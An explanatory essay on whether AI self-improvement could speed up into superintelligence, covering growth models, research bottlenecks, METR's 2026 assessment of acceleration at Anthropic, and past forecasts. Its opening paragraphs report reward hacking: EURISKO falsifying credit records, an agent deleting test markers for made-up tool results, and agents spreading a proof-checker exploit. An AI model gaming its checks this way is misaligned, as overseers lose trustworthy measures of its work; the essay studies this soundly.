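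A more serious danger is that the AI finds a way to score well without doing the task. This happened with EURISKO, one of the earliest self-improving programs, from 1981. EURISKO gave credit to the rules that led to discoveries, and 虎嗅网's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026) recounts that it learned to falsify the record of which rules had made them. In a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues rewarded agents for not making up results from tools they hadn't used. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the test used to detect made-up results.

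Hidden tests help, but they don't solve the problem. Srikanth and colleagues asked their agents to speed up small pieces of code, then put the results into real training programs to see whether the gains survived. The share of gains that were spurious fell from 55% for the original agent to 32% for the final one, even though nobody had selected for this improvement. The final agent had also repaired a faulty scoring script for one of its own tasks. The repair was legitimate, but an agent able to edit its scoring script could also use that ability to inflate its score.

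A trick found by one agent can spread quickly through a group. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent discovered that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others copied the method. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers, and eventually staged a boycott. Genewein and colleagues take this as a hint that AI could help to police such systems, provided the monitors can resist persuasion and don't join in the cheating.

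Nobody has a good test of general ability above human level, and human judges may be unable to tell which of two superhuman answers is better. AlphaZero avoided this problem because the rules of chess determine who has won, however good the players are. Similarly, a proof checker can determine whether a mathematical proof is valid. A self-improving system could therefore become far better than people at games, proofs and some kinds of programming while making little progress at diplomacy or management, so it would not meet the usual definitions of ASI.

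Even in mathematics, writing a good evaluator can be hard. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who used AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions.

Genewein and colleagues suggest two ways forward. AI systems could generate the tests themselves, for example by competing against each other or by setting problems for others to solve. The difficulty is making these tests measure general intelligence instead of skill at the systems' own puzzles. Alternatively, developers could judge a system by an open-ended goal such as scientific progress, which is much harder to achieve with a narrow skill. But it may take years to establish whether a new drug works or a physical theory is right, and until then the system has no score to learn from.

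## Would self-improvement speed up, level off or stop?

The self-improving systems that researchers have built so far ran for days or weeks and improved by a limited amount. I. J. Good expected no such limit, because he thought each improved machine would be better at making the next improvement.

### The weak point in Good's inference

I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design machines better than people can. Chalmers restated this as a proof by induction, the method mathematicians use to show that something holds for every whole number. He argued that the first machine above human level would exceed its creator's intelligence by some ratio, and that each machine could create a successor that exceeded it by at least the same ratio. Enough of these steps would lead to superintelligence, unless something prevented them.

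The weak point is the claim that every machine can match the previous gain. This claim depends on the proportionality thesis, that more intelligence brings proportionately more ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers called this the most crucial assumption in the argument, and his 2012 reply to commentators expressed mild disappointment that none of them had concentrated on it.

Small differences in the pattern of gains lead to completely different outcomes. Each series below starts with a 10% gain:

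| Gain in each generation | Total after 10 generations | Generations needed for 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 11%, 12.1%, and so on (rising by a tenth) | 4.4 times | 20 |
| Always 10% | 2.6 times | 49 |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, and so on (10% divided by the generation number) | 1.33 times | More than 10¹⁹ |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, and so on (halving) | 1.21 times | Never |

The last series, which Chalmers gives as an example of diminishing returns, stops about 21% above its starting point. The third never stops growing, but it grows too slowly to matter in practice.

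With steady gains of 10%, the thesis has to hold for just 49 generations, and only for one type of machine that people know how to build. But the argument depends on what counts as a 10% gain in intelligence. Chalmers admits that if it works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. On that scale, the same machines would improve by equal amounts, so each gain would be a smaller percentage than the last. He therefore restricts the argument to scales that roughly match our ordinary judgements of intelligence.

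He thought gains might even grow, because a slightly better designer can produce a much better design. He gave the example of Alan Turing, whose design ability he considered only a little above average. Turing helped create the computer, while an average person would have created nothing of importance.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replied that this is a single case from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that the thesis holds through dozens of later generations. He added that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design a computer, so greater intelligence doesn't necessarily bring greater design ability. Both objections seem right, and they leave the thesis unsupported, though they don't show that it is false.

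The induction also doesn't show how long the process would take. If each generation took two years, 49 of them would take 98 years. But a machine that designs faster computers could run on them and do its next two years of work in less time. If each generation ran twice as fast as the one before, the second would take one year, the third six months, and the whole infinite series four years. Chalmers calls this a "speed explosion" and traces the idea to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. The laws of physics would eventually stop the speedup, but possibly only far above human speed.

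### How much research does the next improvement take?

Economists pose the problem more usefully by replacing intelligence with quantities that a company could measure. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop in which better AI systems add to the research workforce, which then produces still better AI systems. The rising difficulty of research works against this loop. Bostrom's 2014 book expressed these opposing forces as a fraction, in which the rate of improvement equals the design effort applied divided by how hard the system is to improve.

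The standard growth model makes this precise with three quantities:

- **A** is software efficiency, the amount of AI work that a fixed stock of chips can do.
- **E** is cumulative research effort, meaning all the research done so far.
- **r** is the return to research, the number of times A doubles whenever E doubles.

In symbols, A = k × E^r, where k is a constant that sets the units. If AI does all the research and the stock of chips stays the same, each doubling of A doubles the amount of research done per month. But the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one. If r is 1, that is twice as much, so every doubling takes the same time. If r is 2, it is only 1.4 times as much, so each doubling takes less time than the one before.

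This table assumes that the first doubling takes a year:

| r | Research needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Months taken by the first four doublings | Time until software is 1,000 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 12, 24, 48, 96 | About 1,000 years |
| 0.8 | 2.4 times | 12, 14, 17, 20 | 25 years |
| 1 | 2 times | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 1.8 times | 12, 11, 10, 8 | 6 years |
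| 2 | 1.4 times | 12, 8, 6, 4 | 3 years |

So self-improvement speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. It never quite stops in this model, even when r is low. When r is above 1, the formula gives infinite efficiency at a definite date, which only means that the model no longer describes reality by then.

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Tom Davidson explains that r is usually estimated by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. If efficiency triples in a year while inputs double, efficiency has doubled 1.6 times and inputs once, so r is 1.6. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. The range covers everything from a rapid explosion to a process that takes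 centuries.

These estimates may also be too high, because some algorithms work better on larger training runs. In Davidson's invented example, a new technique makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient but a large one four times as efficient. Companies have been training on more compute each year, so part of the measured gain comes from the extra compute and would disappear with a fixed stock of chips.

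As a correction, Davidson suggests measuring the gain at the earlier year's computing budget. Suppose a company's 2026 model used 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and matching it with 2025 methods would have taken 10²⁶, an apparent gain of 3.3 times. If the company instead runs its 2026 methods on the 2025 budget of 10²⁵ operations, it might find that the 2025 methods need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match the result, a gain of 2.5 times. Davidson considers the difference small and wants AI companies to publish the figures. With these numbers, however, the estimate of r falls by about a quarter, which would hardly matter if r were 3 but would take an estimate of 1.2 below the threshold.

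### Do ideas get harder to find?

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back. The first fish are in shallow water and bite easily, while the later ones are deeper and more wary. In drug discovery, his example, every billion dollars of research in the 1950s, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty drugs approved in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to fewer than one. He thinks artificial researchers would face the same decline, because the difficulty comes from the problem, not the researcher.

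Computer chips are his most relevant case. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up Moore's law, the doubling of transistor numbers about every two years, took roughly 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971, because chip research had become that much less productive.

But Bloom's figures are consistent with self-improvement speeding up. Over those 43 years, the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled about four times. By this measure r was around 5, far above the threshold. Ideas did get harder to find, but each one multiplied the capacity of every chip that followed. If chips had done the research themselves, progress would have accelerated until something else limited it, such as the time it takes to build a factory.

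Thorstad reasonably answers that more transistors don't mean proportionately more intelligence. The best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential growth in computing power produced only linear improvement.

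How much this proves depends on the scale used to measure progress, as Chalmers warned. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a player with a 400-point lead should score about ten times as much as the opponent, and one with an 800-point lead about a hundred times as much. Steady progress in rating points is therefore exponential progress in the odds of winning. Weather forecasting does have diminishing returns, because each extra day of foresight requires measurements that are more accurate by a fixed multiple. Progress in AI design could follow either pattern.

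Thorstad also objects to the speed that believers expect. In a model from Bostrom's book, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. Past growth of this kind has been a poor guide to the future. In 1960, researchers fitted a similar curve to the world's population and projected that it would become infinite in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and when Thorstad wrote, the United Nations expected the population to peak at around 11 billion.

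He concludes that the hypothesis is an extraordinary claim and that its defenders haven't supplied extraordinary evidence. This is a fair criticism of the fastest versions of the hypothesis. It is a weaker objection to the claim that machines will eventually reach superintelligence, because a quantity that doubles every two years grows about a thousandfold in twenty years, even if the doubling never speeds up.

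### Bottlenecks

The slowest part of a process limits how fast the whole can go. Thorstad points out that if a program spends nine-tenths of its time on steps that engineers can make instantaneous, the whole program becomes only ten times faster.

The same applies to research that AI can only partly automate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formula for the most research that people and AI could do together, even with unlimited computing power:

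maximum research = L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

L is the research that people could do alone, and α (alpha) is the share of tasks that AI can do. σ (sigma), which is below 1 here, measures how easily more work on one task can make up for less work on another. When σ is 0, extra work can't compensate at all, just as extra engines can't make up for a car's missing wheel.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Maximum if σ = 0 | Maximum if σ = 0.5 |
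|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

Cheaper AI can't get past these limits, because research eventually has to wait for the people doing the remaining tasks. The limits rise only if AI can take over more of those tasks. When only the last few percent are left to people, a small disagreement about what AI can't do becomes a large one about how fast research could go.

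If researchers spend half their time writing code and AI can't help with the rest, even instantaneous coding can at most double their output, according to an online discussion of an analysis by Thomas Kwa of the AI evaluation group METR. The researchers could test many more ideas, but would come up with good ones about as often as before.

Computing power may be a tighter limit than people. Researchers have to train models to test their ideas, and a million artificial researchers sharing one computer would spend most of their time waiting to use it. Clever researchers might get by with fewer or smaller experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, uses data from four leading AI companies to estimate how far extra researchers can replace extra compute. In the basic analysis, they can replace it fairly well, which would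 allow an explosion. When the analysis accounts for frontier experiments needing ever larger models, adding researchers is of little use without adding compute, and vice versa. Which result applies depends on whether lessons from small models carry over to large ones.

Other limits look easier to get around, at least for a while:

- **Time.** Training a leading model can take months, however quickly the researchers think. But a company that doubles the efficiency of training can choose to train an equally good model in half the time instead of a better one in the same time.
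- **Data.** Developers could run short of good human writing. Genewein and colleagues think they may overcome this fairly smoothly by training models on data that the models generate through practice, in simulations and in the real world. That works best where a program can check the results.
- **Money.** Investment in AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year. An industry that spent $500 billion in one year and kept up that pace would be spending about $120 trillion six years later, roughly the output of the entire world economy.
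- **Physics.** Thorstad notes that the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that new chip plants already cost billions of dollars. AI could help to design better chips, but somebody would still have to mine the materials, build the plants and supply the power.

### Multiplying the researchers

The main reply to all this is that artificial researchers can multiply far faster than human ones. Genewein and colleagues base theirs on effective compute, meaning computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. They estimate its growth from three trends:

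- Hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar each year.
- Companies spend about 2.5 times as much on it each year.
- Algorithms need about a third as much computing each year to reach the same performance.

Together these give 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which they round down to tenfold a year. Ten years at that rate would multiply effective compute by 10 billion, so for every copy of an AI that a company can run today, it could then run more copies than there are people.

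Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). Suppose AI did 1% as much research as people and its output grew tenfold a year. It would match all human researchers after about two years and do nearly ten times as much after three. The paper concludes that total research would start to grow at the AI rate, fast enough to fit a century of technological progress into less than a decade.

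Adding researchers can make up for ideas becoming harder to find, as it did in the chip industry. In the growth model, an r of 0.5 leads to a severe slowdown only if the stock of chips is fixed. If companies increased that stock 3.75-fold a year (1.5 × 2.5), research effort would grow fast enough for software efficiency to settle at 3.75-fold growth a year too. Self-improvement would then continue at a steady pace that depended on how quickly companies could buy chips, and would slow down when they ran short of money.

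Genewein and colleagues note that the best AI systems may each need much more compute than today's, which would leave fewer copies, and that a company might spend much of its extra compute on experiments or simulations. It is also unclear how effective compute turns into ability. If each step forward takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, tenfold annual growth in compute produces one step a year, but if ability rises in proportion to compute, it also grows tenfold a year. They accept that recursive self-improvement could in principle make growth faster than exponential, but growth in natural systems typically follows an S-shaped curve, and nobody knows at what point AI's growth would start to slow.

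### What METR found at Anthropic

The best current evidence comes from inside Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, estimates that the company is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment from Anthropic but used its models for free, mostly for data analysis.

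The main public estimate of the speed-up uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less specialised for benchmarks than those of its competitors.

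METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause but thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of not helping other developers. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the analysis of bottlenecks is among the material removed. He also reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations shaped the finding.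 The models Anthropic has released could be read as showing one jump and otherwise steady progress, and the acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included.

If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the result. (She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.)

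1. Progress comes from both training compute and better algorithms. If each used to contribute half and compute is growing no faster than before, algorithmic progress has to triple for the total to double. If compute contributed less, algorithmic progress has to speed up less. Cotra allows for two to three times.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and the compute is fixed, output rises with the square root of labour. Two to three times the output therefore takes four to nine times the labour.
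3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Her guess is about ten times.

Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, close to her figure. Both sides can cite these numbers, because AI is already doing a great deal for researchers, but a roughly tenfold gain in their labour has only doubled the pace of progress.

One doubling also can't show whether self-improvement will speed up, level off or stop. It speeds up only if faster progress leads to still faster progress. After a year, that would look much the same as a single jump in pace followed by steady growth at the new rate, or the early part of an S-shaped curve. Researchers could tell these apart with several more years of measurements like METR's, especially if companies published their research inputs as well as their results.

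Anthropic has its own threshold for this kind of acceleration. As Cotra describes the policy, the company reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra judged from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed it. In early November the company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10 it said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. METR thinks the change may have come earlier. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that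 those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outside estimates of their training compute have typically been too high.

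If software has been the main source of progress, a shortage of chips for larger training runs would do less to stop it. By Cotra's reasoning, algorithmic progress would also have had to do little more than double, and labour little more than quadruple, to produce the pace METR measured. But Kaplan described compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Companies need it to find better algorithms, even if the final training run is modest, so his account doesn't rule out the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu examined.

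### Would better programming improve everything else?

Even if self-improvement kept speeding up, it might improve only some abilities. It would strengthen the skills used in AI research, chiefly programming, mathematics and the design of experiments. A superintelligence would also have to far exceed people at negotiating, teaching, judging character and virtually everything else. If these abilities didn't improve along with the research skills, that would be what Chalmers calls a "correlation obstacle". He considers it an open question how closely they would track each other.

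Chalmers thought that, depending on how we measure intelligence, it might go along closely with calculation and much less closely with wisdom.

He gave two reasons for optimism. First, the abilities have to rise together in only one type of system, provided that people could build it and it could build better versions of itself. Second, a machine that is good at designing AI doesn't need the other abilities itself, as long as it can create systems that have them. For example, a machine that programs very well but is bad at diplomacy might still build a system that is excellent at it.

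The link between programming and other abilities can also be quite loose. Suppose a system needs 1,000 times human programming ability before its successors have 100 times human ability at some other task. With 10% gains per generation, a thousandfold gain in programming takes 73 generations, compared with 49 for a hundredfold gain. The successors would reach 100 times human ability at the other task later, but they would still reach it as long as gains in programming eventually produce gains at that task and don't run out first.

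The second reason is subject to the evaluation problem, because the programmer needs a way to tell whether the diplomat is any good. Simulated negotiations would help only if the simulated people behaved like real ones. Progress at such tasks could therefore lag far behind progress at programming, even if the programmer became vastly superhuman.

METR's evidence comes largely from tasks with clear answers, so it can't show how much of the acceleration extends to other tasks. GPT-6 Astra did far better on the hardest FrontierMath problems than on office procedures, which suggests that progress on tasks without clear answers already lags considerably.

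## When do forecasters expect it, and how good have their forecasts been?

People have been predicting dates for superintelligence since 1965, and every date that has passed was too early. But most forecasts of specific AI achievements from the past few years were too late.

### The first dates

I. J. Good thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody came close, but he claimed only better-than-even odds, so a single miss proves little about his judgement.

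Chalmers lists several later predictions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, now one of the best-known opponents of building ASI, predicted in 1996 that a "singularity", or intelligence explosion, would come by 2021. He based the date on extrapolating the speed of computers, and by 2010 he no longer endorsed the date or the method. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in 2005 that human-level AI would arrive by 2030. Chalmers's impression in 2010 was that most neuroscientists thought this overoptimistic, but it looks much more plausible now.

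The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific years because a critic had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) stood by the same dates and called the arrival of such intelligence the most likely "non-catastrophic outcome". He was right about 2005, and 2030 is still four years away. His forecast could also come true without ASI, since he counted people whose intelligence had been raised by computers or biology.

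Bostrom made a case in 1998 for superhuman AI within the first third of this century, which ends in 2033. He estimated that matching the brain would take between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second, and that the fastest supercomputers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. They did so in 2005 and 2018, as he had predicted, but without the software to make them intelligent. His forecast for software was much worse. He made a "wild guess" that neuroscientists would need about fifteen years to learn enough about the brain for engineers to copy its basic principles.

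In a 2008 postscript, however, Bostrom explained that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately and that he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%, so it would be unfair to treat that year as his prediction.

### Forecasts that were too slow

Since 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has asked computer scientists, economists, other specialists and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) for numerical forecasts (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). One panelist, the writer Benjamin Todd, later compared his own and other people's forecasts with what happened. The table uses figures from Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

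| Milestone | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
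| Solving a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (AI researchers) | Autumn 2026 |

A software task's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it. Todd's two test forecasts were too low, and most people's were even lower.

The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers were asked when AI would solve problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, and their median answer was 2054. Todd counts OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026 as a solution to one of them. In November, Aaronson reported that a mathematician had used Anthropic's models to prove a more general version of another, the Riemann hypothesis. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the most confident quarter of LEAP's experts had given an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem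 by 2040, or substantially help to, while the least confident quarter had given 30%. Todd had put the chance by the end of 2027 at 7%. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted such progress in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he assumed it would slow partway back to the older trend. He also misread low scores. On a typical test, a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a model with a very low score may be closer to a high score than it looks.

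We can't infer from these errors how wrong the same forecasters are about ASI. AI has improved fastest at tasks that are easy to score, such as tests and proofs. Most forecasters also correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output by now. A forecaster could badly underestimate AI's progress in mathematics and still be right that AI is a long way from outperforming humans in virtually every domain.

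Company leaders have tended to make the opposite mistake. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September. The only one that had come true was that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The failures included Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would be writing 90% of code by then. The site picks the "loudest" predictions, which probably makes leaders look worse than they are, and some of the misses were only late. For example, Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code. Todd found that when leaders said something would happen in six months, it usually took between six and eighteen.

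### What AI researchers told surveys

Müller and Bostrom ran the first well-known survey about superintelligence in 2012 and 2013 and reported it in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. 170 people responded, including AI researchers and attendees at conferences on the subject. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of it by 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

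Respondents could also tick "never". Seven did so when asked for the year by which the chance of human-level AI would reach 50%, so they thought it would probably never exist. When asked about 90%, 28 ticked "never", or about one in six. They may still have thought human-level AI likely, but they saw at least a 10% chance that it would never come. Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their averages.

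They then asked how soon after human-level AI a machine would greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median answers were a 10% chance within two years and a 75% chance within thirty. Most respondents therefore expected superintelligence to follow but considered a sudden jump unlikely.

The research group AI Impacts has run the largest surveys. In 2023 it got answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and asked different groups of them about two milestones:

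- **High-level machine intelligence**: AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047.
- **Full automation of labour**: for any occupation, somebody could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116.

The 69-year gap makes little sense, because jobs consist of tasks. A machine that can do every task can do every job, so the second milestone should come no later than the first. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains that full automation also requires companies to deploy the technology. But AI Impacts defined it by the machines that people *could* build, whether or not anyone uses them. The respondents more likely gave different answers because the two questions made them imagine different things.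 If we treat them as the same question and combine the answers, the date becomes 2073, according to *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?*

AI Impacts also varied the form of the question. It asked some people for the year by which the chance would reach 50%, and others for the chance by a particular year. The second group's answers tend to imply later dates.

AI researchers' forecasts have shifted by more than a decade in both directions. *Forecasting AI Progress* describes a 2019 survey of people who had also answered in 2016. Their combined date for high-level machine intelligence had moved from 2062 to 2076, just before large language models took off. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after the release of ChatGPT, researchers' date moved 13 years earlier. Doing AI research evidently doesn't make someone good at predicting the field's long-term future, but the surveys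 do show how widely informed people disagree.

### The forecasts of 2026

Most current forecasts are about AGI or automated AI research, not ASI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers that its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) gave in April and May. AGI here means a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

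The panelists answered before the autumn's mathematical results. Even before the survey closed, AI had nearly reached the level they forecast on one question. The median expert expected AI to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of the year, and METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, three days before the survey closed.

LEAP's figures are also easy to misread. Panelists predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the scenario of very rapid AI progress fitted best. The average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose it, according to the corrected wording quoted in *Introducing LEAP*. Readers of an earlier report took this to mean that experts saw a 23% chance of very rapid progress by 2030. But an expert could have given the same answer while being sure that the panelists who chose that scenario would be wrong.

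Forecasting platforms have produced earlier dates than the panels. In July 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, was 2033 for a "general AI system" and 2027 for a "weakly general" one. The general system has to pass a demanding conversation test and assemble a model car, among other things, so it must be versatile but need not outperform the best humans. In early 2026, prediction markets and models based on computing power mostly pointed to the 2030s, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

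The best-known forecast of an early date is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), which describes in detail how AI might take over AI research and become superintelligent. The title refers to the year they considered most likely when they published it. Their median dates were somewhat later, because they put most of the probability after 2027 even though they thought it the most likely single year.

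They have since revised their forecasts repeatedly. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than their previous model had. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved their dates slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, but admitted that nobody knew how long a task an AI would have to handle before it could replace programmers altogether.

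METR's report on Anthropic then changed their minds. In November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast two milestones, assuming that nobody deliberately slows the work down much:

- A **superhuman AI researcher** will probably arrive in 2027. With such a system, a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than employ the best in the world without AI.
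- A **top-expert-dominating AI**, better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, has a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. The range covers the different team members' estimates.

The second comes close to ASI but doesn't have to be *far* better than the experts. In August, even the team's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance that by November AI would be speeding up progress as much as METR's report implies, so it was reasonable for the team to change their forecast. But most of their new dates come from extending recent trends, which may not continue.

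Other commentators found the update too large. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, though he would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objected to the step from the first milestone to the second, because an AI that excels at AI research may still lack the data to learn diplomacy or management. This is a strong objection to the 2028 date, because METR measured only how fast Anthropic's research is going, which gives someone who already doubted that step no new evidence about it.

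Company leaders mostly give dates for AGI, often without defining it. By April 2025 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted it within about five years. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's Dario Amodei described what he prefers to call "powerful AI" in more demanding terms, as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026, or much later. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by different groups, notes that these leaders know most about the next generation of systems, but still predicts that progress will take longer than they say, perhaps only a few years longer. The leaders also have a commercial reason to sound confident, since they are raising money to build the technology.

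Nobody can fairly score a forecast that doesn't define what it predicts. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its predictions for the coming year with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) notes in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the report never specifies what would count as AGI, though it does include grades for its earlier predictions each year. Of the previous ten, two were rated correct, five partly correct and three wrong.

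In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society, and reject the view of it as a separate, superintelligent species. They expect AI's economic and social effects to take decades, because organisations change slowly. That forecast is about the use of AI, so a superintelligence in a laboratory wouldn't immediately refute it. They also predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right about both tasks, AI will never surpass people in every domain, though it might still do so in "virtually all".

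### What a forecast of "when" leaves out

Many of these forecasts can't show whether superintelligence will ever arrive, because of how people asked the question or processed the answers. AI Impacts told its respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. Such forecasts exclude much of what Chalmers called defeaters, so a person could agree with every date and still expect a war or a ban to prevent superintelligence.

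The statistical analysis can also remove "never" from the results. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each respondent in the AI Impacts surveys gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts fit a smooth curve to each respondent's answers, then combine the curves. They usually use a gamma distribution, which always rises to 100% eventually. Someone who gives a 10% chance by 2040, 20% by 2060 and 25% by 2100 may well think the total will never pass 30%, but the fitted curve still treats arrival as certain.

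LEAP's question does allow for the possibility that AGI won't arrive, at least by 2100. The 2050 date assumes that it arrives before then, so the experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is not 50% but roughly 80% × 50%, or 40%. On these figures, the overall chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. (Multiplying two medians gives only a rough answer.)

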